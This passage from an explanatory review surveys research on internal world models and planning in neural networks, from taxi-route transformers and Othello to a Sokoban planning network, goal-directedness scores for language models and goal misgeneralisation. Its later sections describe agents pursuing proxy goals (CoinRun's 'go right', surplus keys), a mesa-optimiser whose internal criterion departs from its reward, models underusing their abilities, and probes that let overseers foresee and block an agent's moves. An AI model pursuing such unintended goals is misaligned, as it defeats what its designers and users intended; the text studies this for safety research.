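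At layer 18 of 48, the best-matching signature identified the taxi's position at least 90 per cent of the time for 99.6 per cent of intersections. The 2024 probe had already read the taxi's position from this network with 99 per cent accuracy, so this result alone adds little. A map must also show where the streets lead. To test this, Beckmann and colleagues added an intersection's signature to the activity, gave the network a turn, and checked which signature grew most. The correct next intersection's signature grew most for 76.6 per cent of 8,934 streets and was in the top five for 93.3 per cent. They also trained probes to predict the next intersection from the activity during ordinary rides. At intersections left out of the training, the probes were right for 89.2 per cent of legal turns, including turns the taxi did not take.

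In their main intervention, they tried to change where the network represented the taxi as being. They chose two intersections one move away from the same destination, but in different directions. When the taxi reached the first, they subtracted its signature and added that of the second. If the network uses the map, it should then choose the turn that leads to the destination from the second intersection, even though the route in its input still ends at the first. It did so in 93 per cent of 200 test cases, compared with 8 per cent when the team used the signatures of random intersections and none without the edit. Over nearly 25,000 cases, the edit raised the average probability of that turn from 10 to 57 per cent.

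The network also tracks its position as it goes instead of recalculating it from the list of turns. On rides of about 30 moves, the accuracy of reading the current position fell from 99.8 to 14.8 per cent when the team erased the position signatures from earlier steps. When they left the last six signatures in place, accuracy was 91.7 per cent.

To choose a direction, the network uses a separate circular pattern of activity that represents the bearing from the taxi to its destination. Beckmann and colleagues call this pattern a goal compass. When the researchers set it to a bearing of their choice, the taxi typically travelled within 18 degrees of that bearing. When they removed it, more than 99 per cent of turns were still legal, but the share of rides that reached a distant destination fell from 94 to 23 per cent.

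### Where navigation still fails

Beckmann and colleagues attribute the impossible streets to overlap between signatures, which can cause errors even when the map is good. The network packs about 4,500 signatures into a space where 244 dimensions hold most of the variation, so they can't all be independent. This is called superposition, and it works as long as the signature of the true position is strong. When that signature weakens and the background activity grows, another intersection's signature can dominate, and the network then favours a turn that is legal at that other intersection.

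The 2024 map-drawing test makes this likely. Its origins and destinations are typically 32 moves apart, compared with 9 in training, so the taxi more often has already made at least 60 moves and still has at least 20 to go, which is rare in the training data. Such situations make up 0.1 per cent of ordinary rides and 5.4 per cent of the test rides, but account for 57 per cent of the rides that leave the street plan. Overall, the network made an illegal turn on 8.5 per cent of the test rides and reached the destination on 81 per cent.

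When a network confuses two intersections, it often still picks a legal turn, because intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar signatures. It can then use the positions stored from earlier steps to correct the mistake.

The forced detours have a similar effect. A single forced turn doesn't disturb the position signature any more than an unforced one. But the turn the network ranks lowest nearly always leads away from the destination, so repeated forcing produces long, improbable rides that are still far from the destination.

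The new analysis casts the most doubt on the compression test. Beckmann and colleagues inspected 146 pairs of routes, 94 of which failed the test, and in every pair they could read the correct shared intersection from the network's activity after each route. The failures arose later, during the continuations. When they kept the routes fixed and only moved the destination further away, the score fell from 0.98 to 0.17. At least for this network, the test therefore mostly measures performance on long journeys rather than whether the network represents two routes as leading to the same place.

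To test the whole explanation, the researchers added the correct intersection's signature after every move. Legal rides in the map-drawing test rose from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent, successful rides with detours from 63 to 72 per cent, and the compression score from 0.52 to 0.69. This is good evidence that losing track of the taxi's location is one of the network's problems. But more than a quarter of the detour rides still failed, and the edit requires someone outside the network to know where the taxi is.

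Two smaller networks show that navigation can improve without a better map. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) point out that a transformer can look back at its entire input at every step, so ordinary training does not push it to keep a compact summary of where it is. They trained one network on the random walks in the usual way and another that also had to predict its own next internal state. Beckmann and colleagues tested both and found maps about as good as the large network's. Yet the first network lost its place a third as often as the large one and completed 78 per cent of detour rides, while the second lost its place a sixth as often and completed 79 per cent. Part of the improvement may come from longer training, since the smaller networks went through the data six times and the large one once.

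Van Duijn and colleagues suggest that an agent built on a language model could instead keep an explicit map in a file, or a program that simulates its surroundings, and that people could inspect either one. The agent would still have to keep track of its position on the map, which the random-walk network sometimes fails to do.

### Training data and the Othello networks

The positive results apply only to networks that learned from random walks. Signatures identified the position reliably for 12.7 per cent of intersections in the shortest-path network and 17.1 per cent in the noisy-path network. Probes for where the streets lead were right for 23.5 and 12.2 per cent of turns respectively. A trained probe recovers position from the shortest-path network much better than signatures do, but edits based on that probe seldom change the next turn as they should. The 2024 conclusion that the map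 is incoherent seems broadly right for these two networks, although both have a working goal compass.

The network that found the shortest route 97 per cent of the time has a poor map of Manhattan. It hardly needs a better one for familiar journeys, because approximate directions and fragments of the street plan are enough. This doesn't conflict with the proof that general agents must contain a world model, because that proof covers only agents that succeed at a wide range of goals.

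The noisy-path network's training lacked variety, because sensible routes leave out most of the ways one can move through a city. The amount of training doesn't explain the difference between this network and the large random-walk network, since they are the same size and the noisy-path network processed nearly twice as much text. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports that a different training method makes networks trained on shortest routes more robust to detours, but its test forces a detour at only 1 per cent of turns.

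Experiments with the board game Othello show the same contrast. In 2023 a group led by Kenneth Li trained small transformers on lists of moves, without giving them the rules or a picture of the board. As van Duijn and colleagues recount, probes could recover the whole position from the networks' internal activity, and when Li's group edited that activity to represent a different position, the networks predicted moves that were legal in the new position. Later work found that linear probes were enough if they classified each piece as "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white.

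Vafa and colleagues applied their tests to two of these networks, one trained on randomly generated games and the other on championship games. The two had scored about equally on standard checks. On the new tests, the random-game network scored 0.98 for compression and 1.00 for distinction recall, while the championship network scored 0.00 and 0.27. When the team replaced one move in ten with a random legal one, the random-game network still played 97 per cent of games without an illegal move, compared with 5 per cent for the championship network.

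Van Duijn and colleagues attribute the difference to coverage, since random play reaches all kinds of positions, most of which experts avoid. This explanation fits the Manhattan results well. However, a random move also takes the championship network into positions unlike any it has trained on, so some of its failures could come from misusing an internal board that is more accurate than its moves suggest. Beckmann and colleagues did not examine that network.

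### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

People often hope that a network trained to predict will learn the principles behind what it predicts and apply them to new problems. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests this with an "inductive bias probe". A learner's inductive bias is how it generalises from only a few examples. The probe gives the network a small new task and looks at how it generalises. Despite the name, it does not read the network's internal activity.

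For Othello, the team gave every board position a random label, 0 or 1, and retrained the network on 100 labelled games, repeating this with 100 sets of labels. If the network generalises by the board, it should give the same answer for two sequences of moves that lead to the same position. A transformer trained on Othello did no better on this test than an untrained one, and tended to treat different boards alike if they allowed the same next moves. Similarly, Beckmann and colleagues found that Manhattan intersections with the same legal turns had similar signatures, alongside an accurate map. The Othello training did help on another task. When the team retrained both transformers to tell which player had more pieces, the one trained on Othello was right 96 per cent of the time and the other 75 per cent.

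The best-known example concerns planets. The team trained a transformer on ten million simulated solar systems to predict the planets' next positions, which it did almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999 (1 is perfect). They then retrained it to predict the gravitational force on a planet, which depends on the two masses and the distance between them, but its predictions were poor. For each of five samples of solar systems, the team used a program to search for the formula that best fit the predicted forces. It found five different formulas, all nonsensical, including one in which the force depended on one of the masses and not on distance at all. The same search found Newton's law every time when the team applied it to predictions from a simple method that was given the true masses, positions and velocities.

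Three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) also did mostly poorly in a small version of the test. But they had to fill in hundreds of values from ten examples, without being told that the values were forces.

Like the tests of the Manhattan networks, the inductive bias probe is behavioural, so a network could contain the right information and still fail to use it on the new task. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, examined the orbit network's internal representations and found that the information itself was poor. The 2025 team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 separate symbols, and a transformer starts with no information about which symbols stand for neighbouring places. Training had only partly corrected this. The network represented a circular orbit as four blurred clusters, and a network that can't recover distances accurately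 can't work out a force that depends on them.

Liu and colleagues fixed this by giving a transformer the coordinates as ordinary numbers and adding some noise during training so that small errors would not build up. What the transformer learned then depended on how many past positions it was given. With a long stretch of the orbit, it fitted an ellipse and continued the curve, as the astronomer Kepler did. With only the last few positions, it developed an internal representation of the force, as in Newton's theory. An ellipse is a coherent description of an orbit and predicts it well, but it doesn't contain the force, so a network that has learned only to fit ellipses is poorly prepared for a question about gravity.

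## A puzzle-solving network that learned to plan

An agent with a map can plan a whole route before it sets off, but the Manhattan network might not. It keeps track of its position and the bearing to its destination, which is usually enough to pick the next turn. That approach would often fail in Sokoban, a puzzle game in which a player pushes boxes onto target squares. Stepping into a box moves it one square in the same direction, unless a wall or another box blocks it. The player can't pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there, and if the corner isn't a target, the level can't be finished. A push that looks like progress can therefore make a level impossible long before the mistake becomes obvious.

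Each level in these experiments has four boxes and four targets on an 8-by-8 board. Researchers train agents on a set of 900,000 levels and test them on levels outside that set, so an agent can't rely on memorised solutions.

### A network without a planning module

Programs that plan usually contain a world model and a search procedure, which uses the model to try out sequences of actions. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) asked whether a network could learn to plan without being given either. "Model-free" means that the designers provide no component for predicting the next state, though the network might still develop one during training.

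Their network, the DRC ("deep repeated ConvLSTM"), has a memory with the same layout as the board. In the version that performed best, each of three layers holds 32 numbers for every square and updates them mainly from the numbers at that square and its neighbours. The network runs through its layers three times before each move, and each run is called a "tick". Its memory carries over from one move to the next. It learns only from reward. It gains 10 points for finishing a level and 1 point for each box it pushes onto a target, and it loses 1 point for each box it pushes off a target and a small amount for every move.

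After a billion steps of training, the DRC solved 99 per cent of test levels, compared with 84 per cent for an agent with a built-in procedure for simulating future moves. It also solved more levels when the team made it stand still for a few steps at the start, which gave it extra computation, known as thinking time, before its first move. Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour alone, and by that standard the network plans. But many learned rules of thumb might produce the same behaviour, so other researchers looked inside the network.

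### Reading a plan square by square

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) set a stricter standard in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. They count an agent as planning only if it forms sequences of possible future actions, evaluates them by their predicted consequences, and acts on the result. After training on 250 million moves, their DRC network solved 97.3 per cent of unseen levels.

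They guessed that a plan would take the form of arrows on the board. They trained one set of probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and another set to predict the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Either answer can be "never", which is correct for most squares. Each probe reads only the 32 numbers that one layer holds for that square.

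A probe that always predicted "never" would usually be right, so the team used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both false alarms and misses. The scores, averaged equally over the five possible answers, were 0.80 to 0.86 for the agent's moves, depending on the layer, and 0.87 to 0.93 for box pushes. Probes that read the same square of the board instead of the network's activations scored 0.23 for moves and 0.25 for pushes.

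That baseline is easy to beat, because one square of the board gives little information about the rest. When the probes could read a 3 by 3 patch, the scores from the board rose to 0.46 and 0.52. The scores from the network rose only to about 0.89 and 0.94, which suggests that the network stores most of its information about a square's future at that square.

The team also tested whether the network stores its plan as a list of moves in order. Probes for these moves did only a little better on the network's activations than on the raw board, even though they could read a whole layer. The plan therefore seems closer to a marked-up map of the board than to a list of moves.

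A network with fixed habits might also contain information that predicts its future moves, so Bush and colleagues drew the arrows after each tick to see whether the plan changes as the network computes. In one level, the arrows first showed a box going down a short corridor, where it would have blocked the agent from reaching another box. Over the next few ticks, they shifted to a longer route that left the corridor open. In other levels, arrows led from two boxes to the same target until the arrows from one box switched to a different target. When the team added a wall across a planned route, the arrows changed to go around it. When the team removed a wall to open a shortcut, the arrows switched to the shortcut in only some levels. These are selected examples from handmade levels, so they don't show how often the network corrects a bad plan.

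### A search from both ends

The arrows tended to grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time. Computer scientists call this bidirectional search, and it is efficient because two short chains can meet in the middle. Suppose a board has one box, at B2, and one target, at D4. Each arrow shows which way a box on that square would go:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
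| A | | | | |
| B | | box → ↓ | → | ↓ |
| C | | ↓ | | ↓ |
| D | | → | → | target |

In the first round, the network puts two arrows on the box's square, B2, one pointing right and one pointing down. It also puts an arrow on each of two squares beside the target, C4 and D3, pointing into the target. In the second round, the arrows from the box extend to B3 and C2, and the arrows from the target extend back to B4 and D2. The arrows now form two complete routes of four pushes each. A search from the box alone would have needed four rounds. The box can leave B2 in only one direction, so the "right" and "down" arrows there suppress each other until one is left. If C4 were a wall, its negative value would spread back along the upper route and erase that route.

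This is a simplified version of the algorithm that Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI found by examining the connections of another DRC network (*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, 2025). They found that individual numbers in the memory hold the arrows directly. For example, one number at a square is high if a box there will go right. Some connections copy an arrow to the next square along a route, and others copy it to the square before. Connections that continue in a straight line are stronger than those that turn, so a route tends to turn only when it can't go straight on.

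Several tests support this account. Across its three layers the network holds 96 numbers for each square, and the team identified 59 of them as holding parts of the plan. Erasing what these 59 had carried over from the previous step reduced performance by 57.6 per cent. Doing the same to the other 37 reduced it by 10.5 per cent, while doing it to a random 37 of the 59 reduced it by 41.3 per cent. In a level with a dead end, the team made the negative values at the wall positive, and the planned route went straight through the wall. In a level with two equally good routes, cutting the connections between "right" and "down" left both routes active.

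The team also used their explanation to improve the network. On very large boards, the arrows fade before the chains can meet. Strengthening the connections that maintain the plan let the agent solve a 40-by-40-square level, but strengthening them too much made the plan chaotic.

These connections form part of a world model in the strong sense, since they encode where a box ends up after each push and rule out pushes into walls. Training on reward alone produced them. The proof that general agents must contain a world model doesn't cover this network, because it applies only when an agent can get from any state to any other, and a Sokoban player can't undo a bad push.

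### Changing the plan

To test whether the arrows guide the agent's behaviour, Bush and colleagues edited them. They built 200 levels in which the agent can walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and another 200 in which it can push one box to a target by a short or a long route. Without interference, the agent takes the short route. At every step, the team added the probe's pattern for "never" to the squares on the short route. Until the agent had set off along the long route, they also added the pattern for that route's initial direction at its start. They counted an edit as successful if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the edits with random patterns of similar size.

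| Layer edited | Agent's path, probe's patterns | Agent's path, random patterns | Box's route, probe's patterns | Box's route, random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random patterns worked surprisingly often, perhaps because any disturbance along the short route sometimes keeps the agent off it. Their success rates also varied widely, with standard deviations of up to 38 percentage points. The comparison is most convincing for box routes at layer 3, where random patterns almost never worked.

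Edits can also help the agent. In another 200 levels, it starts near a box next to a target at the entrance to a corridor. Pushing the box onto the target earns a point immediately but blocks the way to a second box at the far end. The agent solved none of these levels unaided. When the team added an arrow for the agent stepping into the corridor, or for pushing the first box out of the way, it solved levels it would otherwise have failed.

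All these levels were handmade for the experiments, and edits are less reliable on ordinary difficult levels. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues tried to change individual directions in the plan on the hardest standard levels in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024). Edits to box directions worked 49 per cent of the time on average, and edits to the agent's own direction worked 7 per cent of the time. One reason is that the agent tended not to follow an edit if the push would obviously have made the level unsolvable. When the team counted an edit as successful if any of the three alternative directions worked, the figures rose to 82.5 and 20.7 per cent.

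Differences between the tests may explain why the success rate for the agent's own direction is low here, while the rates in the handmade levels were above 90 per cent. In those levels, Bush and colleagues marked a whole path as "never", and walking was the only choice at issue. In ordinary play, the arrows for the agent matter only when it isn't pushing a box, as Taufeeque and colleagues point out in their 2025 analysis. When that team edited the numbers that hold the arrows instead of using a probe's pattern, they succeeded 86 per cent of the time for boxes and 53 per cent for the agent. They think the probes also give weight to activity that merely correlates with the plan.

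### Planning and thinking time

If the network searches for a plan, extra computation before the first move should improve the plan. Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five steps, or 15 ticks, and the arrows predicted its later actions with steadily increasing accuracy. They also varied the length of the corridor in levels like those with the blocked entrance. The agent needed no thinking time to solve at least half the levels when the corridors were two squares long, but it needed three extra steps when they were fourteen squares long. This fits a search that works back from the far end one stretch at a time, and would be harder to explain with rules of thumb.

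The same team saved a copy of the network after every million moves for the first 50 million moves of training. For each copy, they measured how well probes could read the arrows and how many more of 1,000 medium-difficulty levels the agent solved when given five steps of thinking time. The two measures rose together. This correlation is fairly weak evidence by itself, since many things improve early in training. But the copies that gained most from thinking time were also those whose plans improved most during it, which ties the benefit more closely to the plan. In the network that Taufeeque and colleagues analysed, the directions already suppressed one another after 19 million steps, less than 1 per cent of the way through training.

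The agent also makes extra moves that give it time to plan. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) found that it sometimes walks in a circle near the start of a level without touching a box, even though every move reduces its reward. Its plan improves faster during these circles than at other times. Forcing the agent to stand still for six steps at the start removed about three quarters of the early circles. When the team trained versions that were penalized less for waiting than for moving, waiting replaced many of the circling moves.

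### Whether the network searches, and for what

The 2024 study concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search in the full sense of generating several plans, evaluating each and choosing the best. The team had found no sign that the network held several plans at once or recorded how good each one was. The later study of the connections, however, found routes that exist side by side and compete. The strength of an arrow acts as a rough evaluation, since a link to a target strengthens a route and an obstacle weakens it. This seems enough to call the process a simple search.

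The designers rewarded short routes by penalising every move, but the network's search favours routes it can complete quickly. The arrows don't record length, but short routes usually win because their two halves meet sooner. To separate speed from length, Taufeeque and colleagues wrote two unfinished routes into the network's memory, one of 13 squares and one of 7, each two squares short of the target. The network chose the longer route. When the longer route was instead three squares short, the network chose the shorter one.

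The team therefore describes the network as a mesa-optimiser, a trained system that pursues a goal through its own internal reasoning. Safety researchers worry that such a goal could differ from the one the designers trained for. The difference here is harmless, and only an artificial edit exposed it, but it shows that a criterion inside a network can match the reward in ordinary play and differ from it in other situations.

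### Reading and redirecting an agent

These results are useful for controlling an agent because they allow a warning before it acts. The probes in the 2024 study detected at least 90 per cent of box pushes 50 steps ahead, so an overseer could see a planned push into a corner and block it. However, the plan is least reliable at the start of a level, when a warning would be most useful, because it is still forming. On hard levels, the F1 score for box pushes was only 0.51 when the agent began to walk in a circle, compared with 0.68 at the same stage of other levels. An overseer at that point would see many planned pushes that never happen.

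It also helped that the researchers knew what to look for and where. Anyone who has played Sokoban can guess that a plan involves the directions in which boxes move, and the network's memory has the same layout as the board. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (Du and Chung, 2026) tested how much a group of AI agents could discover without this help. The agents were given a trained DRC network and asked whether it plans, with no access to the published findings or the web. On average, the group recovered 75.8 per cent of Bush and colleagues' findings. It did best at finding what to probe for, was weaker at editing plans, and did not discover that the network searches from both ends. The findings had been public since 2025, so the language models behind the agents may have been trained on them. But two other research systems, using some or all of the same models, recovered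 at most 19 per cent, partly because they chose unsuitable things to probe for early on.

Nobody knows how far the results extend beyond this setting. Bush and colleagues found similar signs of planning in DRC networks of other shapes, in a network without a memory, and, more tentatively, in an agent that plays a small version of Pac-Man, but all of these agents act in small grids. Even in the Sokoban network, which has only 1.29 million adjustable values, Taufeeque and colleagues can't explain when the agent switches from one box to another, or why a trivial change to an obstacle sometimes changes the plan. A language model has no memory laid out like its surroundings, so a plan inside one would be harder to find.

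Changing the agent's plan also does not change its goal. In the 2024 study, the agent usually formed and followed a better plan once the team stopped pushing it towards a worse one. After every successful edit in the handmade levels, the agent still put the boxes on the same targets. An engineer with the same access to the delivery robot could send it down a different street, but if training had taught it to leave every parcel on the nearest doorstep, it would still do so there.

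## A language model finding its way through a grid

The Sokoban network learned one game from one reward, so researchers could be fairly confident about what its plans were for. A language-model agent usually gets its goal from a sentence in a prompt, and it may not use all its ability to pursue that goal. If it fails, it may not have tried as hard as it could, or it may have lacked the ability to succeed, and the failure alone doesn't show which.

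### Measuring goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, start from an idea of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, that we are justified in ascribing a goal to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. They measure how much better the goal predicts the system's actions than random guessing does. For a single decision between k actions, the measure is

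MEG = max over β of the average of [ln π_β(a | s) − ln(1/k)].

MEG stands for "maximum entropy goal-directedness". π_β is an imaginary agent that pursues the goal with a reliability set by β. In situation s, it chooses action a with probability proportional to e^(βu), where u is the action's expected utility. When β is zero it chooses at random, and when β is very large it nearly always takes the best action. The formula uses the β that best fits the real agent.

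In their example, a mouse can go left or right, and there is cheese on one side. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the best-fitting imaginary agent does the same, and the average logarithm of its predictions is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing gives ln 0.5 = −0.69, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for two options.

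This measure doesn't separate purpose from ability. A mouse with a poor sense of smell might follow its nose on every trial and still go the right way on only 60 per cent of them, which would give it a score of 0.02. The measure also depends heavily on which goals the researcher considers. Any agent that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the maximum score for the goal of producing exactly those actions, so MacDermott and colleagues warn against scoring a language model on goals about its own text.

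Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, correct for ability directly. Their formula is

GD = (R − R₀) / (R_c − R₀),

where R is the agent's average score on a task, R₀ is the average score of random actions, and R_c is the best average score that the agent's abilities allow. A value of 1 means that the agent makes full use of its abilities, and 0 means that it does no better than chance.

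Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two of three blocks, which are 6, 8 and 10 centimetres high. It can measure the blocks as often as it likes, but each measurement contains random error. The best tower is 18 centimetres high, and choosing two blocks at random gives 16 on average. In a separate test, the model only has to estimate heights. If it chose blocks using equally accurate estimates, its towers would average 17.6 centimetres. In the real task they average 17.2, so its goal-directedness is (17.2 − 16) / (17.6 − 16) = 0.75. Another model might measure so badly that its abilities allow an average of only 16.8 centimetres. If its towers do average 16.8, it scores 1, even though they are shorter than the first model's.

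Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Besides this task, the models had to divide blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, build such towers despite random errors and irrelevant passages from Wikipedia, and do all of this without knowing the heights in advance. Most models fell short of full goal-directedness, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash coming closest. Every model measured less carefully when estimating heights was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task, taking fewer measurements per block. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but measured each one only once before going ahead.

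The models ranked in roughly the same order across the four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects the model as well as the task. The score also differs from skill, since GPT-4 and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building specified towers when that was all they had to do, but did no better than other models when they also had to plan the towers. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped, but it still performed far below what its abilities allowed.

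All eight models are now out of date, so the method matters more than the scores. The method assumes that a model performs as well as it can in the short tests of ability. If it underperforms there too, R_c will be too low and the score too high. The method also covers only the goal in the prompt. A model that stops measuring early may instead be following its training to keep answers short.

### GPT-OSS-20B in the grid

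An agent can also make a wrong move because it is mistaken about its surroundings. To test for this, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to read an agent's map of its surroundings from its internal activity and judged its moves against that map in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. The agent was GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model whose internal activity anyone can examine.

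The model received a grid as text, with one symbol per square, and instructions to reach the goal in as few steps as possible. At each turn it reasoned briefly in writing, then moved up, down, left or right. The grids were 7, 9, 11, 13 or 15 squares wide and equally tall, with six wall densities ranging from open floor to a maze without loops. The team made ten grids for each combination of size and density and ran the agent ten times on each grid, stopping a run once it reached 1.5 times the length of the shortest route. A move counted as correct if it lay on a shortest route.

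The agent could see the whole grid except in tests where the team hid squares until it came near them. In those tests, it walked into walls and retraced its steps, and even the much stronger GPT-5.1-Thinking backtracked needlessly. It would have been very hard to tell whether an agent made such mistakes because it lacked ability or because it was only weakly pursuing the goal.

In the fully visible grids, the share of correct moves fell from 97 per cent at the smallest size to 79 per cent at the largest, and from 100 per cent on open floor to 67 per cent in the densest mazes. Rotating, reflecting or transposing a grid made no significant difference, nor did swapping the start and the goal. The agent's moves therefore seem to depend on the layout rather than on a habit such as favouring one direction.

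The team then added keys. When the agent needed a key to open a locked door in its way, it succeeded in 100 per cent of runs. When they removed the door, making the key useless, the agent still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs. It made few wrong moves in these grids, but 75 per cent of those moves took it closer to the key. In another set of grids, two routes to the goal were equally short and a useless key lay on one of them. The agent picked up the key in 67 per cent of runs. It reached the goal in 71 per cent, compared with 76 per cent in the same grids without a key.

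### Judging moves by the agent's own map

To decode the map, Arghal and colleagues recorded the model's activity at the end of the prompt, just before it began to reason. They gave a probe this activity and the coordinates of a square, and trained it to classify the square as agent, goal, wall or open floor. On 11-by-11 grids, a nonlinear probe (a small neural network) classified about 70 per cent of squares correctly on average and 76 per cent at best, while a linear probe classified 39 per cent correctly.

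The decoded map usually marks the true positions of the agent and the goal, but it also marks several neighbouring squares. The most likely square for the agent or the goal is, on average, less than two squares from the true one, even on the largest grids. The map is much less accurate for walls.

This is a weaker finding than the map of Manhattan in the route-finding network, because GPT-OSS-20B has the whole grid in its prompt. The decoded map would therefore not count as "learned" by Li and colleagues' standard. It shows how much of the layout is still available in one place after the model has read the grid. Because the linear probe did poorly, it is also unclear how much of the map the nonlinear probe computes itself.

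For every step, the team computed the shortest routes on the decoded map and checked whether the agent's move lay on one of them.

| Grid size | Moves right on the real grid | Moves right on the decoded map | Share of moves wrong on the real grid that were right on the decoded map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 97.3% | 90.1% | 48.3% |
| 9 | 95.2% | 88.2% | 42.4% |
| 11 | 84.1% | 77.3% | 74.2% |
| 13 | 79.4% | 78.5% | 64.5% |
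| 15 | 78.7% | 78.5% | 60.1% |

The last column averages 58 per cent and ranges from 88 per cent in grids with few walls to 37 per cent in the densest mazes. Arghal and colleagues conclude that a substantial share of the agent's failures may come from an inaccurate map rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

The 58 per cent is weaker evidence than it sounds, because some wrong moves would match the decoded map by chance. Shifting the goal by a square or two on any map changes which moves are right. The team also calculated that, of the moves that were wrong on the decoded map, 87 per cent were right on the real grid at size 7 and 61 per cent at size 15. Together, these figures mean that on the smallest grids about 9 moves in every 100 were right only on the real grid and about 1 was right only on the decoded map. On the largest grids there were about 13 of each. If the agent steered by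 the decoded map, that map should predict its moves better than the real grid does, but it doesn't at any size.

Arghal and colleagues think the problem arose because they reduced a blurred map to one position for the agent and one for the goal. When they allowed for the three, five or ten most likely positions, the decoded maps accounted for more of the agent's moves than the real grid did. Their explanation may be right, but allowing more positions also gives almost any move a better chance of counting as correct.

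### What reasoning changes

After the model had reasoned, the same kind of probe recovered the map less accurately, with accuracy falling from about 75 to 60 per cent. The probe also became worse at finding both the agent and the goal.

The team also tried to decode the agent's plan. They trained a small network to predict the agent's next ten moves from its internal activity. The network predicted all ten together, so it could not use one predicted move to guess the next. The best decoder predicted the next move correctly 41.5 per cent of the time from activity before reasoning and 66.5 per cent from activity after reasoning. Activity after reasoning gave better predictions for sequences of up to four moves, but activity before reasoning was better for five or more. The decoder got all of the first five moves right in 7.3 per cent of cases using activity before reasoning, compared with 0.1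 per cent for random guessing.

Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the model's activity away from the general layout and towards the next action. The results fit that explanation, but losing the map may matter little, since the model can still read the grid in its prompt. The plan decoder also misses a good deal, because it got a third of the next moves wrong even at the end of the reasoning, when the model has normally chosen its move.

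To test whether the model uses the decoded information, the team edited its activity. They made pairs of 7-by-7 grids that differed in the position of the agent or the goal, so that no move was right in both, and copied activity from one grid into the model while it was working on the other. Copying a single layer did not change the agent's move in any of 456 attempts, even when they replaced the activity at the grid symbols. Copying all the layers at once did change the move, but at the grid symbols this comes close to giving the model a different grid to read.

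So nobody has shown that the decoded map causes the agent's moves. In the Manhattan and Sokoban networks, by contrast, editing the map or the plan usually changed behaviour as expected. Still, the failed edits don't show that GPT-OSS-20B has no working map. The information may be spread over many layers, as Arghal and colleagues believe. If so, the unedited layers could make up for an edit to one of them.

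### Goal misgeneralisation

An agent that goes out of its way for a useless key resembles one that Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained in mazes of keys and chests for *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. That agent earned reward only for opening chests, and opening each chest used up a key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so it was always worth picking up another key. In later mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were worthless and the delay was a disadvantage.

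Langosco and colleagues call it goal misgeneralisation when an agent remains competent in a new environment but pursues something that merely coincided with reward in training. Their best-known example is CoinRun, a video game in which the agent runs past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the team put it elsewhere, the agent usually ignored it and ran skilfully to the end of the level.

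Goal misgeneralisation differs from reward hacking, because the reward in CoinRun was correct and the agent earned it throughout training without exploiting a flaw in it. But "reach the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward in training, and "go right" seems to be easier to learn. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves more generally that if training is ambiguous between two goals, it may produce an agent that pursues the unintended one outside training.

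More varied training often helps. The CoinRun agents did much better when just 2 per cent of the training levels had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find it anywhere. But in a maze where the agent had to find cheese, Langosco and colleagues had to spread the cheese over a fairly large area before the agent stopped relying on its location. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies a similar maze and proposes concentrating training on levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. These should include levels where the cheese is not in its usual corner.

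Training usually has several stages, and a goal learned in an early stage can survive the later ones. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents in small mazes to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. They then trained most of the agents again on a different object. Every training maze held only one object, so nothing taught the agents how to choose between two. When offered pairs of objects, including new ones, the agents still chose fairly consistently. The researchers fitted a score for each object to three quarters of the pairs. For 90 per cent of the remaining pairs, these scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often.

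Brown and Young explain the lasting effect of early goals with a simple model. An object's value to the agent is the sum of the values of its features, and training on an object raises the values of its features until the total is high enough. Suppose the total must reach 4, and the agent learns shapes three times as fast as colours. Training on a red cross gives "cross" a value of 3 and "red" a value of 1. A black cross in the next stage then starts with a value of 3, so training adds only 0.75 to "cross" and 0.25 to "black". The red cross is now worth 4.75 and the black cross 4. The agent would therefore tend to choose the object from its earlier training over the one it was trained on last.

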